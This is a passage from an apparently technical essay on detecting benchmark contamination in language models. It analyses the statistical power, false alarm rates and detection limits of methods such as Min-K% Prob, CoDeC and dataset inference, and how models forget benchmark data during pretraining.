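| MMLU, test | 100% | 7.40, 5.46 | 0.99, 0.81 | 26%, 24% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 8.40, 4.47 | 0.00, 0.10 | 23%, 21% |
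| ARC-Challenge, training | 50% | 7.72, 5.94 | 0.15, 0.33 | 27%, 22% |
| ARC-Challenge, test | 0% | 7.72, 5.99 | 0.80, 0.57 | 21%, 36% |
| DROP, training | 50% | 6.04, 4.28 | 0.07, 0.01 | 23%, 31% |
| DROP, test | 0% | 5.50, 4.07 | 0.16, 0.30 | 31%, 24% |
| GSM8K, training | 25% | 7.87, 6.12 | 0.61, 0.28 | 27%, 22% |
| GSM8K, test | 0% | 7.88, 6.23 | 0.41, 0.07 | 21%, 30% |
| HumanEval, test | 25% | 6.88, 5.16 | 0.07, 0.36 | 28%, 14% |

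The order test flagged BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, before the model had trained on it but did not flag it afterwards. On the next-item quiz, where guessing would score 25%, the largest gain was on ARC-Challenge's test questions, which were not in the training data.

Samuel and colleagues call the fall in the Min-K% scores surprising, since contamination should make text more probable. But an average of log-probabilities cannot be positive, so the published figures have probably lost their minus signs. If so, a change from 7.40 to 5.46 means the text became more predictable, as it should have. However, the untouched sets became more predictable by almost as much. The score changed by 1.78 on ARC-Challenge's training questions and 1.73 on its test questions, and by 1.75 and 1.65 on GSM8K's. Min-K% Prob responded to training on text of that kind, but it hardly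 distinguished the questions the model had trained on from similar ones it had not.

MMLU is the clearest case of several detectors missing the same contamination. The model had trained on every question, yet it did no better than guessing on the next-item quiz, and the order test, the completion test and the wording quiz also found little or nothing. Small samples explain part of this. Samuel and colleagues had also replaced the original answers, which left less verbatim text for the model to remember.

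### Seven flags, and no pair with two

Sun and colleagues publish every detector score, so readers can calculate from their tables how often the three detectors agree. Seven of the 154 tests (4.5%) produced a flag. Each flag was on a different pair, so no two detectors flagged the same one.

If the flags marked real contamination and the detectors were strong, some flags should have fallen on the same pair. With three independent detectors of 80% power, fewer than one in ten of the contaminated pairs that get any flag would get exactly one, yet all seven flagged pairs got exactly one. Random flags would often produce this pattern. If three Min-K% flags, three TS-Guessing flags and one order-test flag were placed at random among the 42 pairs that all three detectors tested, they would fall on seven different pairs about 68% of the time. Each detector may instead have found a different kind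 of exposure, but nothing in the tables supports that explanation over chance.

The number of flags is equally ambiguous. The expected share of tests that give a flag is

π × power + (1 − π) × false alarm rate

With a false alarm rate of 5%, 154 tests would produce about 7.7 flags if all fourteen models were entirely clean. They would produce the same number if all fourteen were thoroughly contaminated but the detectors had no power, meaning they flagged contaminated pairs only as often as clean ones. The seven flags are evidence against the combination of 60% of pairs being contaminated and the detectors having 80% power, which should have produced about 77.

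These figures are based on a 5% false alarm rate for every test, but only the order test is designed to have that rate. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds for the other two tests without measuring how often clean models cross them, so the match between 4.5% and 5% may be a coincidence.

The seven flags fell on only four models. Seven flags placed at random among the 154 tests would fall on four or fewer models about 7% of the time, so the clustering is weak evidence of something other than chance. Contamination could cause it, but so could an ordinary trait of a model. For instance, if Qwen2.5-3B were unusually good at inventing plausible wrong options, that would explain both of its flags.

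### Near misses that the rule ignores

A rule that records only flags and passes does not show how close each score came to the threshold. Only one of the 56 order-test p-values fell below 0.05, but nine lay between 0.050 and 0.099, and eight of those nine belong to models that Sun and colleagues kept. That makes ten p-values below 0.10, where clean models on exchangeable benchmarks should produce between five and six. If the tests were independent, ten or more would occur by chance about 5% of the time. They are not fully independent because every model received the same benchmark files, and a file with related questions side by side would lower the p-values of many models together.

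Qwen2.5-14B came closest to a flag most often. It passed with p-values of 0.072 on ARC-Challenge, 0.639 on MMLU, 0.053 on TruthfulQA and 0.057 on GSM8K. Fisher's method combines independent p-values into one by computing

X = −2 (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ln *p*₃ + ln *p*₄)

If a model is clean on all four benchmarks, X follows a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom, twice the number of tests. For Qwen2.5-14B, X is 17.8, and the combined p-value is about 0.023. A screen that applied a 5% threshold to the combined p-value would have removed the model.

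OLMo-7B shows the opposite pattern. It has the only order-test flag, on TruthfulQA (p = 0.044), but its p-values on the other three benchmarks are 0.633, 0.846 and 0.495, and the combined value is about 0.35. The screen kept Qwen2.5-14B and excluded OLMo-7B, even though the order test gives more reason to suspect Qwen2.5-14B when all four benchmarks are combined.

Qwen2.5-14B's combined p-value of 0.023 is still weak evidence of contamination. It is the lowest of the fourteen candidates' values, and if all fourteen models were clean, at least one would have a value that low about 28% of the time. Fisher's method may also be less specific than the researcher wants, because a low value suggests contamination on at least one of the benchmarks without identifying which.

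### What the exclusions cost

Each model had to pass eleven tests. If the tests were independent and each had a false alarm rate of 5%, a clean model would fail at least one 43% of the time. Screening fourteen clean models would then exclude about six on average, compared with the four that Sun and colleagues excluded.

Because the rule removes whole models, excluding those four removed twenty pairs. Seven had a flag, nine had passed every test, and four were the unscreened RepliQA pairs.

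Fewer models make it harder to find out whether a rewrite works. By the normal approximation, the smallest average improvement that Sun and colleagues' one-sided paired test detects 80% of the time, at the 5% level, is

(1.645 + 0.842) / √*n*

where *n* is the number of models and the unit is the standard deviation of the improvement from one model to another. With fourteen models this is 0.66 standard deviations, and with ten it is 0.79. Removing only the flagged pairs would have recovered much of the loss:

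| Benchmark | Models left, whole models removed | Models left, flagged pairs removed | Smallest detectable effect, flagged pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 10 | 10 | 0.79 |
| MMLU | 10 | 13 | 0.69 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 12 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 14 | 0.66 |
| RepliQA | 10 | 14 | 0.66 |

ARC-Challenge would have gained nothing, because all four excluded models had a flag there.

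The loss affects the main result, since Sun and colleagues report that no meaning-preserving strategy significantly improved resistance on every benchmark. That standard also requires unanimity. If a strategy truly improved resistance by 0.7 standard deviations on all five benchmarks, and the five results were independent, it would reach significance on all of them about 19% of the time with ten models, 32% with only the flagged pairs removed, and 41% with all fourteen models. Even a strategy that worked would probably have failed this standard, and the exclusions made failure more likely. This does not affect the finding that heavier rewrites lose fidelity, which does not depend on a significance test.

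The rule also removed OLMo, even though both of its flags were borderline and researchers could have checked its exposure directly. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data, so researchers can search it for the benchmark's questions. Few developers disclose their data, which makes OLMo a more valuable candidate than most. A screen should give the option of a direct search more weight than borderline detector scores.

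### Removing pairs or removing models

Contamination is a property of a model and a benchmark together, which favours removing individual model-benchmark pairs. The best argument for removing the whole model is that a developer who failed to filter ARC-Challenge out of the training data may well have failed to filter out MMLU too.

The strength of this argument depends on how reliable the flag is. Suppose half of all developers are careless, with 90% of their models' pairs contaminated, and the other half are careful, with 30% contaminated. Before any test, a pair has a 60% chance of being contaminated. If a detector with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate flags a model on one benchmark, the chance that the same model is contaminated on another rises to about 74%. With 10% power and the same false alarm rate, it rises to only about 66%. A weak detector's result on one benchmark, whether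 a flag or a pass, is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to discard or trust the model's other pairs.

Keeping the same models throughout also makes benchmarks easier to compare. Sun and colleagues average fidelity and resistance over the models and then compare the averages across benchmarks. If each benchmark used a different set of models, some of the differences between benchmarks would come from the models. A researcher can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for the models that passed on every benchmark and for all the model-benchmark pairs that passed.

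### Correcting for the number of tests

Statisticians who run many tests usually make each one stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. With eleven tests per model, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0045, and OLMo's p-value of 0.044 no longer counts as a flag.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but increases misses, which do more harm in a screen. False alarms matter more when a researcher wants to accuse a developer of training on a benchmark. In a search for a clean starting model, a false alarm only rules out one candidate, while a miss can spoil the experiment. For a test with normally distributed scores and 80% power at the 5% level, correcting for eleven tests reduces power to 45%, and correcting for all 154 reduces it to 18%.

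Requiring two flags instead of one to exclude a pair has a similar effect. With three independent detectors of 80% power and a starting estimate of 60% that a pair is contaminated, about 14% of passing pairs would be contaminated, compared with 1.4% under the unanimity rule. In the actual screen, the two-flag rule would have kept all fourteen models.

A researcher who worries mainly about missing contaminated models should loosen the thresholds, but doing so quickly shrinks the sample. Raising the order test's threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 would have removed six of the ten models that Sun and colleagues kept. The remaining four, Llama-3.2-3B, Yi-1.5-6B, vicuna-7b-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-32B, would have been far too few for the paired tests. If the order test has almost no power on these benchmarks, the stricter screen would also have removed the six more or less at random.

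Neither correction works for Min-K% Prob or TS-Guessing as the screen uses them, because they produce scores without p-values. Obtaining p-values would require scores from models known to be clean.

### Limiting the contaminated share of what remains

The unanimity rule fixes a threshold for each detector but doesn't limit the share of contamination that gets through. FTD, a method from ACL 2026, instead bounds the contaminated proportion of the items it keeps as clean. It works with individual items and gives the detectors different weights.

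*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) limits the opposite error, the proportion of unseen items among those that a researcher identifies as training data. This is the right guarantee for someone making an accusation. The paper computes conformal p-values by ranking each item's score among the scores of reference items whose status is known.

To see how such a method can limit contamination among the kept items, suppose a researcher has reference items that the model certainly saw, and a score that tends to be higher for seen text. For each benchmark item, the researcher computes

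*p* = (1 + number of seen reference items that score as low or lower) / (1 + number of reference items)

If an item scores lower than all but three of 199 reference items, its *p*-value is 4/200, or 0.02, and the item looks unlike text the model has seen. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to select items using many such *p*-values. To ensure that, on average, no more than 10% of the items kept from a 1,000-item benchmark are contaminated, the researcher finds the largest *k* for which at least *k* items have a *p*-value of at most 0.1 × *k*/1,000. If 400 items have *p*-values of 0.04 or less, for example, the researcher can keep those 400.

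This procedure reverses the burden of proof. Under the unanimity rule, a detector with no power passes nearly every item. Here, a score with no power gives clean items the same spread of p-values as seen ones, so the procedure usually keeps nothing. That leaves the researcher without a benchmark, but it avoids false reassurance that contaminated items are clean.

The bound also applies to the share of remaining items that are contaminated, which is what distorts the experiment. If that share is at most a tenth, and earlier exposure has no more effect than deliberate exposure, the dilution formula implies that the measured inflation is at least 90% of the true figure.

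Weighting the detectors can help, because a pass from a strong detector is better evidence than a pass from a weak one. In the earlier example, a pass from a detector with 80% power cuts the odds of contamination by about 80%, while a pass from one with 10% power cuts them by only 5%. The unanimity rule gives both passes equal weight. But no weighting can detect exposure that left no trace in any of the scores.

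A guarantee of this kind also needs reference items that the model learned in the same way as the contaminated benchmark items. If the reference items appeared ten times in the training data and the benchmark appeared once, the contaminated benchmark items will score lower than the reference items, and more of them will pass the screen than the bound allows. A researcher who does not know how a released model was exposed to the benchmark cannot easily choose matching reference items. If the training data is secret, it may be hard to find any items that were certainly in it. The researcher could train a copy of the model on known items, but the copy would have learned them more recently than its pretraining data.

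Selecting items separately for each model in an experiment gives each one a different benchmark, so their scores are no longer comparable. A common benchmark could contain only the items that survived for every model. If a different random 60% of GSM8K's 1,319 questions survived for each of ten models, about eight would survive for all ten. Real selections would overlap more than random ones, partly because the models assign low probability to the same questions. The surviving questions would then be the unusually worded ones, and results on them might not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

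## How much exposure a negative result can rule out

A pass is a non-significant result, which does not prove that there is no effect, though researchers are often tempted to read it that way. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that had only 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. Even if one treatment had been better by a clinically important amount, the trial had only a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. It found none, and the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

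Repeating weak tests doesn't solve the problem if researchers interpret each result separately. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five found a significant effect, but together they showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the mostly non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognized the treatment's value.

### Testing for "no more than this much"

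No statistical test can confirm that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but an equivalence test can reject effects as large as a chosen bound. The researcher first sets the bound by deciding what size of effect is too small to matter. In back pain trials, for example, that might be a difference of less than 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale. The null hypothesis is then that the true effect is at least as large as the bound, and the researcher rejects it if the data would be surprising under that hypothesis.

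The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a large positive effect and one against a large negative effect. *Equivalence Tests* notes that a researcher who cares about only one direction can run just that test. One test is enough for contamination, because the exposed fraction cannot be negative. Under the dilution formula, if the exposed fraction is at most 10%, exposure reduces the measured inflation by at most a tenth.

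Suppose a detector's scores average 0 on unseen items and 0.178 on seen ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the scores are normally distributed, its AUROC is 0.55. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the average score has a standard error of 0.032, so a test at the 5% level flags any model that averages above 0.052.

A model that averages 0.050 passes, but the test can't rule out that it saw as much as 57% of the benchmark. That limit comes from adding the same margin of 0.052 to the average and dividing by 0.178. Even for a model that averages exactly 0, the expected score for a clean model, the limit is 29%. Ruling out exposure of 10% or more would require an average below −0.034, which only about 14% of clean models would get by chance. With 1,000 items, this detector therefore can't reliably support a claim of "no more than 10%".

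### The detection limit

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, turn this reasoning into a general limit. Let α be the exposed fraction, *P*₀ the distribution of a detector's results on unseen items and *P*₁ the distribution on seen ones. A randomly chosen benchmark item then gives a result from the mixture

*Q* = (1 − α)*P*₀ + α*P*₁

The researcher has to distinguish this mixture from pure *P*₀. When α is small, the two are nearly the same, even if seen and unseen items look quite different.

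Shihab and colleagues measure the difference between seen and unseen items by their separability, ρ. To compute ρ², divide the probability of each result under *P*₁ by its probability under *P*₀, subtract 1, square the answer, and average over unseen items. If exposure leaves no trace, the ratio is always 1 and ρ is zero. For a benchmark of *m* items, no test of these results can have more power than

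false alarm rate + ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)^*m* − 1)

The second term depends mainly on α × ρ × √*m*. When that product is close to zero, even the best test flags contaminated models barely more often than clean ones. In the example above, ρ is about 0.179. If the model saw 10% of the 1,000 items, no test of those scores at the 5% level can have more than 36% power, and the simple test of the average has 14%.

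The limit for that simple test is easier to use. Let *e* be the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen ones. Shihab and colleagues call this the detector's efficacy. Exposure of a fraction α raises the benchmark's average by α*e* standard deviations, and the average has a standard error of 1/√*m*, so exposure moves it by α*e*√*m* standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 1.64 standard errors to flag the model, and 80% power needs another 0.84. The more exact total is 2.486, so the smallest exposed fraction that the test detects with 80% power is

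α = 2.486 / (*e* √*m*)

For normal scores with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to an *e* of 0.178, and an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to an *e* of 0.358. On 1,000 items, a detector with an AUROC of 0.55 reaches 80% power only if the model saw about 44% of the benchmark, and one with an AUROC of 0.60 only if it saw about 22%. The table also covers two AUROCs reported for Min-K% Prob, 0.521 for the largest Pythia model on the Pile and 0.74 in Shi and colleagues' TruthfulQA experiment.

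| AUROC on single items | *e* | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.521 | 0.07 | none | none | 33% |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | none | 44% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 69% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.74 | 0.91 | 27% | 9% | 3% |

"None" means the test has less than 80% power even if the model was trained on every item. Min-K% Prob would therefore be a fairly good screen for recent, concentrated exposure like that in Shi and colleagues' experiment. For exposure like that in the Pile, it could miss exposure to an entire benchmark of 1,000 questions.

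The detectable fraction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Detecting 10% exposure would take about 19,600 items with an AUROC of 0.55 and about 4,800 with an AUROC of 0.60. The largest benchmark in the screen has 1,319 items.

These figures also assume that the researcher knows exactly what a clean model would score. In practice, the researcher has to estimate that from *n* matched items that the model has not seen, and must replace *m* with

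1 / (1/*m* + 1/*n*)

With 1,000 benchmark items and 1,000 matched ones, the effective number is 500, and the detectable fractions rise from 44% to 63% and from 22% to 31%. With only 250 matched items, they rise to 99% and 49%. A larger benchmark would hardly help in that case, because the effective number cannot exceed 250.

Another assumption is that training on some items leaves the scores of the others unchanged. This failed for Samuel and colleagues' contaminated Llama-2-70B, whose Min-K% scores also rose on questions left out of the training. A researcher who counts ten near-duplicates of one question as ten questions will overstate the power, because together they provide little more evidence than one.

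### Testing the formula on small models

Shihab and colleagues first tested whether a detector's efficacy on one set of texts predicts its power on another. They measured efficacy for six combinations of model and corpus, using Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion. They then mixed seen and unseen texts in known proportions and recorded how often the test flagged the mixture. The predicted power curves explained 83% to 98% of the variation in the observed ones, with an average error of 3 to 11 percentage points. Predictions between 20% and 90% power were less accurate, with average errors of 6 to 25 points.

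However, all six combinations had the same flaw as WikiMIA. The seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier could separate them from the text alone with an AUROC of about 0.95. The experiment supports the method of calculating power from separation, but the separation may have come from subject matter rather than memory.

To remove this flaw, they took 1,400 texts from a single source, either Wikipedia or a news collection, and split them at random. They continued training six small models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, on one half and held out the other half. Nine of the twelve combinations of model and source passed their validity checks. For each of these, they used the formula to choose the number of items that should give 80% power if the model had seen 20% of them.

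The plan fell short in all nine, with actual power between 61% and 74% in eight of them and 1% in the other. Where Shihab and colleagues could estimate the number of items needed, the formula had given a median of 59% of that number. They did not isolate the cause, but they suspect the normal approximation, because the formula had called for only 14 to 72 items and averages of so few scores may be far from normal.

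Simulating the actual test on resampled scores, and adding items until the simulated power was high enough, produced better plans. This method gave a plan in eight of the nine cases, with power between 78.5% and 92%. In the ninth, the simulated power never reached 80%, so the method gave no plan. The formula had called for 22 items in that case, which gave 1% power.

The average score over a benchmark of 1,000 questions should be much closer to normally distributed, so this particular error should shrink. But the nine valid tests used strong detectors, with efficacies between 1.67 and 3.47 (AUROCs of about 0.88 or more), because the models had just trained on the texts several times. Nobody has checked the formula under the conditions that matter most for a screen, with a large model, a weak detector and exposure early in pretraining. Until someone does, it is safest to treat figures such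 as 44% as optimistic.

### A guaranteed bound in the wrong direction

Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the exposed fraction that holds with 95% confidence whatever the shape of the score distribution. They take the difference between the benchmark's average score and that of clean items, subtract a generous allowance for sampling error, and divide by the largest plausible score gap between seen and clean items.

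The allowance is too large for realistic benchmarks. With scores between 0 and 1, 512 benchmark items and 250 clean ones, it is about 0.17. Seen items scored only 0.11 to 0.26 higher than clean ones, so even with the largest gap, the model would need to have seen about 64% of the benchmark before the expected difference exceeded the allowance. In the tests with 512 items, the bound never rose above zero. Certifying an exposed fraction of 10% to 20% would require between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group.

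A test that gives only a lower bound on exposure can't be used to clear a model, even with a larger benchmark. Clearing a model requires an upper bound, and a lower bound of zero is consistent with any amount of exposure.

### Exact text, paraphrases and answers

How well screening works also depends on what the model was trained on. In a separate experiment, Shihab and colleagues planted four copies each of some questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in the data for Pythia-160M's continued training. They held back other SQuAD questions for comparison. They ran this with five random seeds, each time also training a second copy of the model for just as long without the planted questions.

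| Planted text | Gap between planted and held-back questions, beyond the gap in the second copy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrased question with the answer | 0.70 |
| Question with its words shuffled | 0.44 |
| Answer only | −0.01 |

The order was the same for all five seeds. If these gaps carried over to a benchmark of 1,000 items and the researcher knew the clean average, the smallest detectable fractions would be about 8% for exact text, 11% for paraphrases and 18% for shuffled questions. For answers alone, no number of items would be enough.

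The answer-only result would have been misleading without the second copy. The planted and held-back questions differed, with an apparent efficacy of 0.19, but the same difference appeared in the copy that had never trained on the answers.

The comparison between kinds of text is not quite fair. Only 138 of the 200 questions had an acceptable paraphrase, and an answer alone contains less text than a question and answer together. With just five seeds, the differences between neighbouring rows were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model also has less than a sixth of the parameters of the smallest candidate in Sun and colleagues' screen.

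### Three methods for testing a whole dataset

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, designed a version of dataset inference for authors who suspect that a developer trained on their work:

1. Collect the suspect texts and a reference set from the same source that the model cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts.
2. Compute 52 scores for each text, including perplexity, Min-K% Prob and the effect of adding typos.
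3. On part of the data, fit a linear model that learns which scores separate the suspect texts from the reference texts.
4. Apply that model to the remaining texts, and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more familiar.

The third step matters because no single score worked on every kind of text. Maini and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia models and 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, it recognised the training text from every part at a threshold of *p* < 0.1, and it gave no false positives when they compared two sets of unseen text. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts.

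They repeat the test on ten random splits of the data and combine the p-values by

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀)

This protects against false alarms but reduces power. If every split gives a p-value of 0.05, the combined p-value is 0.40, so the model passes even though it would have been flagged on any one split.

The reference set is the difficult part. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them. They then compared two groups of posts that the model had never seen. Dataset inference reported contamination every time, with p-values of 0.002 or less, even though a text classifier could barely tell the groups apart (AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59).

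Their alternative, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, generates the reference text. A second language model trains on some of the suspect texts, then generates new endings for the others. These endings form the reference set, and the real endings form the suspect set. Because generated text has a style of its own, Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. The first uses only the text, while the second also uses scores from the model under investigation. If the second does better, the scores must contain information that the text does not, which they take as evidence that the model trained on the suspect texts. The method gave the right answer for seen and unseen text from all 16 parts of the Pile that they tried. They call the result "inconclusive" if the test finds nothing.

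*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, which needs no reference set. An example usually helps a model predict similar text. If the model reads one GSM8K problem before another, it can pick up the format and vocabulary. A model trained on GSM8K has already learned these, and the extra problem may interfere with its recall of the next one. CoDeC measures the average log-probability of each item with and without another item from the same dataset before it. The score is the percentage of items that become less probable with this context.

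Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and scores in between as ambiguous. CoDeC separated seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%. But most of the seen datasets were parts of large training collections, such as Wikipedia and ArXiv, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, newly released books and a computer's system log. Telling these apart is much easier than telling which half of a benchmark a model saw.

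### 335 tests with known answers

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested the three methods on 25 models. For most of this work, they knew which data the developers had trained on. They first used 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile, to imitate the size of a benchmark. They then used GSM8K, MMLU and DROP with the OLMo 2 models, medical exam questions with medical models, and the fine-tuning data of PLLuM, a family of Polish models.

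Of 335 results, 201 were correct. Their tables imply this breakdown:

| | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen data, flagged | 23 | 1 | 25 | 49 |
| Seen data, missed | 25 | 18 | 14 | 57 |
| Seen data, ambiguous | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Unseen data, passed | 82 | 24 | 46 | 152 |
| Unseen data, false alarm | 14 | 4 | 34 | 52 |
| Unseen data, ambiguous | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

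The three methods together were 60% accurate. Always answering "not trained" would have been 66% accurate, because the data were unseen in 220 of the 335 cases.

Misses matter most in a screen, and LLM Dataset Inference missed 25 of the 48 datasets that models had seen. It correctly passed 82 of the 96 that they had not. If a screen had the same error rates, a pass would lower a 60% chance of contamination only to about 48%, by the Bayes calculation from the last section. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference detected one of 19 seen datasets, so its passes are almost worthless at this scale.

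Some of the correct flags are also doubtful. LLM Dataset Inference flagged GSM8K's training questions for all three OLMo 2 models, which had trained on them, but it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, which the models had not trained on. With PLLuM, it flagged the alignment data (examples of preferred and rejected answers) for all eleven models, although only three had trained on it. When a method flags every model, even its correct flags provide no evidence that a model trained on the data.

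On the Pile, CoDeC flagged all 16 cases of seen text but also all 16 of unseen text, the opposite weakness to that of Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. Zawalski and colleagues had warned of this, because CoDeC measures a model's familiarity with a type of text, which can also come from closely related data. When they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on the rest.

A low CoDeC score does not rule out exposure in a large model either, because a threshold that works for small models can miss a larger one trained on the same questions. All three OLMo 2 models had trained on GSM8K's training questions, but they scored 86% (1 billion parameters), 56% (7 billion) and 17% (13 billion), so CoDeC would have flagged only the smallest. Zawalski and colleagues had noticed that larger models tend to score lower, which they attribute to less reliance on memorisation.

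### Too few items and mismatched reference text

Zarzecki and colleagues trace the errors to small samples and to reference text that differs from the benchmark. Adding items helps only with the first. When the reference text matches the benchmark, a small sample mainly causes misses, and more items raise the power. When the reference text differs, more items make that difference easier to detect, which produces false positives for exposure.

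Suppose that clean benchmark items score 0.1 standard deviations higher than the reference text because they use plainer language. A test at the 5% level then raises a false alarm about 17% of the time with 100 items in each group, and 72% of the time with 1,000. If the reference text is plainer by the same amount, the mismatch hides contamination. With a detector whose AUROC is 0.55, the model would need to have seen 56% of the benchmark for the two groups' average scores to be equal.

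LLM Dataset Inference's false alarms on MMLU and DROP fit this pattern. Zarzecki and colleagues used one part of each benchmark as the reference for another, and suggest that the parts may differ in difficulty, style or construction. The method's misses are harder to explain. On PLLuM's manually written fine-tuning data, with about 1,150 examples in each group, it failed to flag any of the six models that had trained on the data. The small sample probably contributed, but the models may also have retained too little of the data for the method to detect even with a larger sample.

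In Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, a shortage of data causes the mismatch. With 2,000 documents, the generator wrote such unconvincing endings that a classifier could recognise them from the text alone, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. Scores from the model under investigation could add little to the classifier's performance. Zarzecki and colleagues then used reference text from Zhao and colleagues' generators, which had been trained on nearly the whole of each part of the Pile. The classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. All four false alarms disappeared, and the method found 7 of the 16 seen datasets instead of none. It still missed the other nine, so better reference text only partly solved the problem.

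A low exposed fraction reduces power, as a shortage of items does, but more strongly. Because power depends on the product α*e*√*m*, halving the exposed fraction reduces it as much as discarding three quarters of the benchmark. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a different method that needs only the model's written output, but it fails when the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples. The paper argues that dataset inference is no longer suited to such cases. That may be reasonable in a copyright dispute, but a model that has seen 30% of a benchmark can still spoil a controlled experiment.

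Zarzecki and colleagues infer from a negative result that Gemma 3 probably did not train on GSM8K's training questions. They applied LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC to Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, whose developers do not fully disclose their training data. Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on these questions, and its CoDeC scores were consistently lower. The comparison has some value, because any mismatch in the reference text was the same for every family. But in their own tests, LLM Dataset Inference had missed more than half of the datasets that models had seen, and CoDeC had given low scores to two of the three OLMo 2 models, although they had trained on the same questions. Without an estimate of the methods' power on this family, the result cannot put an upper limit on how much of GSM8K Gemma 3 saw.

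## Exposure that leaves little for a detector to find

Larger samples and better reference text help only if the model has retained something for a detector to measure. Some models have retained a great deal. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four base models, which are released without instruction training. Each model received a few solved examples and a question, then kept writing past its answer until it reached a length limit. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, sometimes in their published order. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval this way, along with their reference solutions.

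A low result on this test means much less than a high one, because only complete matches count. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, yet the same model reproduced only 6% of it, probably because many of the reference solutions differ. All four models scored zero on MATH-500, either because they had never seen it or because they had seen it but could not recite it.

Exposure to a benchmark harms an experiment only if it still raises the model's score or makes the score easier to raise. A model that no longer retains the benchmark's text may or may not keep that advantage.

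### Forgetting during pretraining

A model gradually loses what it learned from particular older passages as it trains on new text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how quickly models forget benchmark questions. They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text with questions from seven benchmarks inserted, each repeated between 4 and 144 times. They held back another 10,000 questions and measured the gain from exposure as the difference in accuracy between the inserted and held-back questions.

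With 7 billion tokens of training text, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 20 points in the largest. More training text reduced the gain. Bordt and colleagues measure text in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which an influential study found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. In the smallest model, twelve copies raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount and had no measurable effect at fifteen times.

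In another run, all the copies appeared early, between the first and second Chinchilla amounts of training data. Every level of repetition still raised accuracy after one further Chinchilla amount of clean text, but after five, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave no advantage. The difference in prediction error between seen and unseen questions, which Min-K% Prob depends on, also shrank. A detector that passed such a model would miss the earlier contamination, but the model would still be suitable for the experiment.

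Two conditions slowed the forgetting. When later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the effect levelled off above zero. Questions spread evenly through training also left a stronger effect than questions bunched at the beginning or the end. Copies of a popular benchmark on many websites would probably be spread evenly through training.

Forgetting also occurred in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. They then continued the original training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared, leaving about 2.2 points. If deliberate contamination would add 17 points to a clean model, an experiment that started from this model would measure a gain of about 14.8 points, and many researchers could accept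 an error of that size.

To estimate forgetting in models too expensive to retrain, Bordt and colleagues used weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate at a step and λ is the strength of the decay, the share of an old update that remains after *t* further steps is

(1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γₜλ)

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. Models in the paper's experiments forgot faster than this formula predicts. By this reasoning, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are extrapolations, since an old update also affects the model indirectly by changing later updates. They also don't show that models forget data from the end of training, where developers often put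 their most task-focused data.

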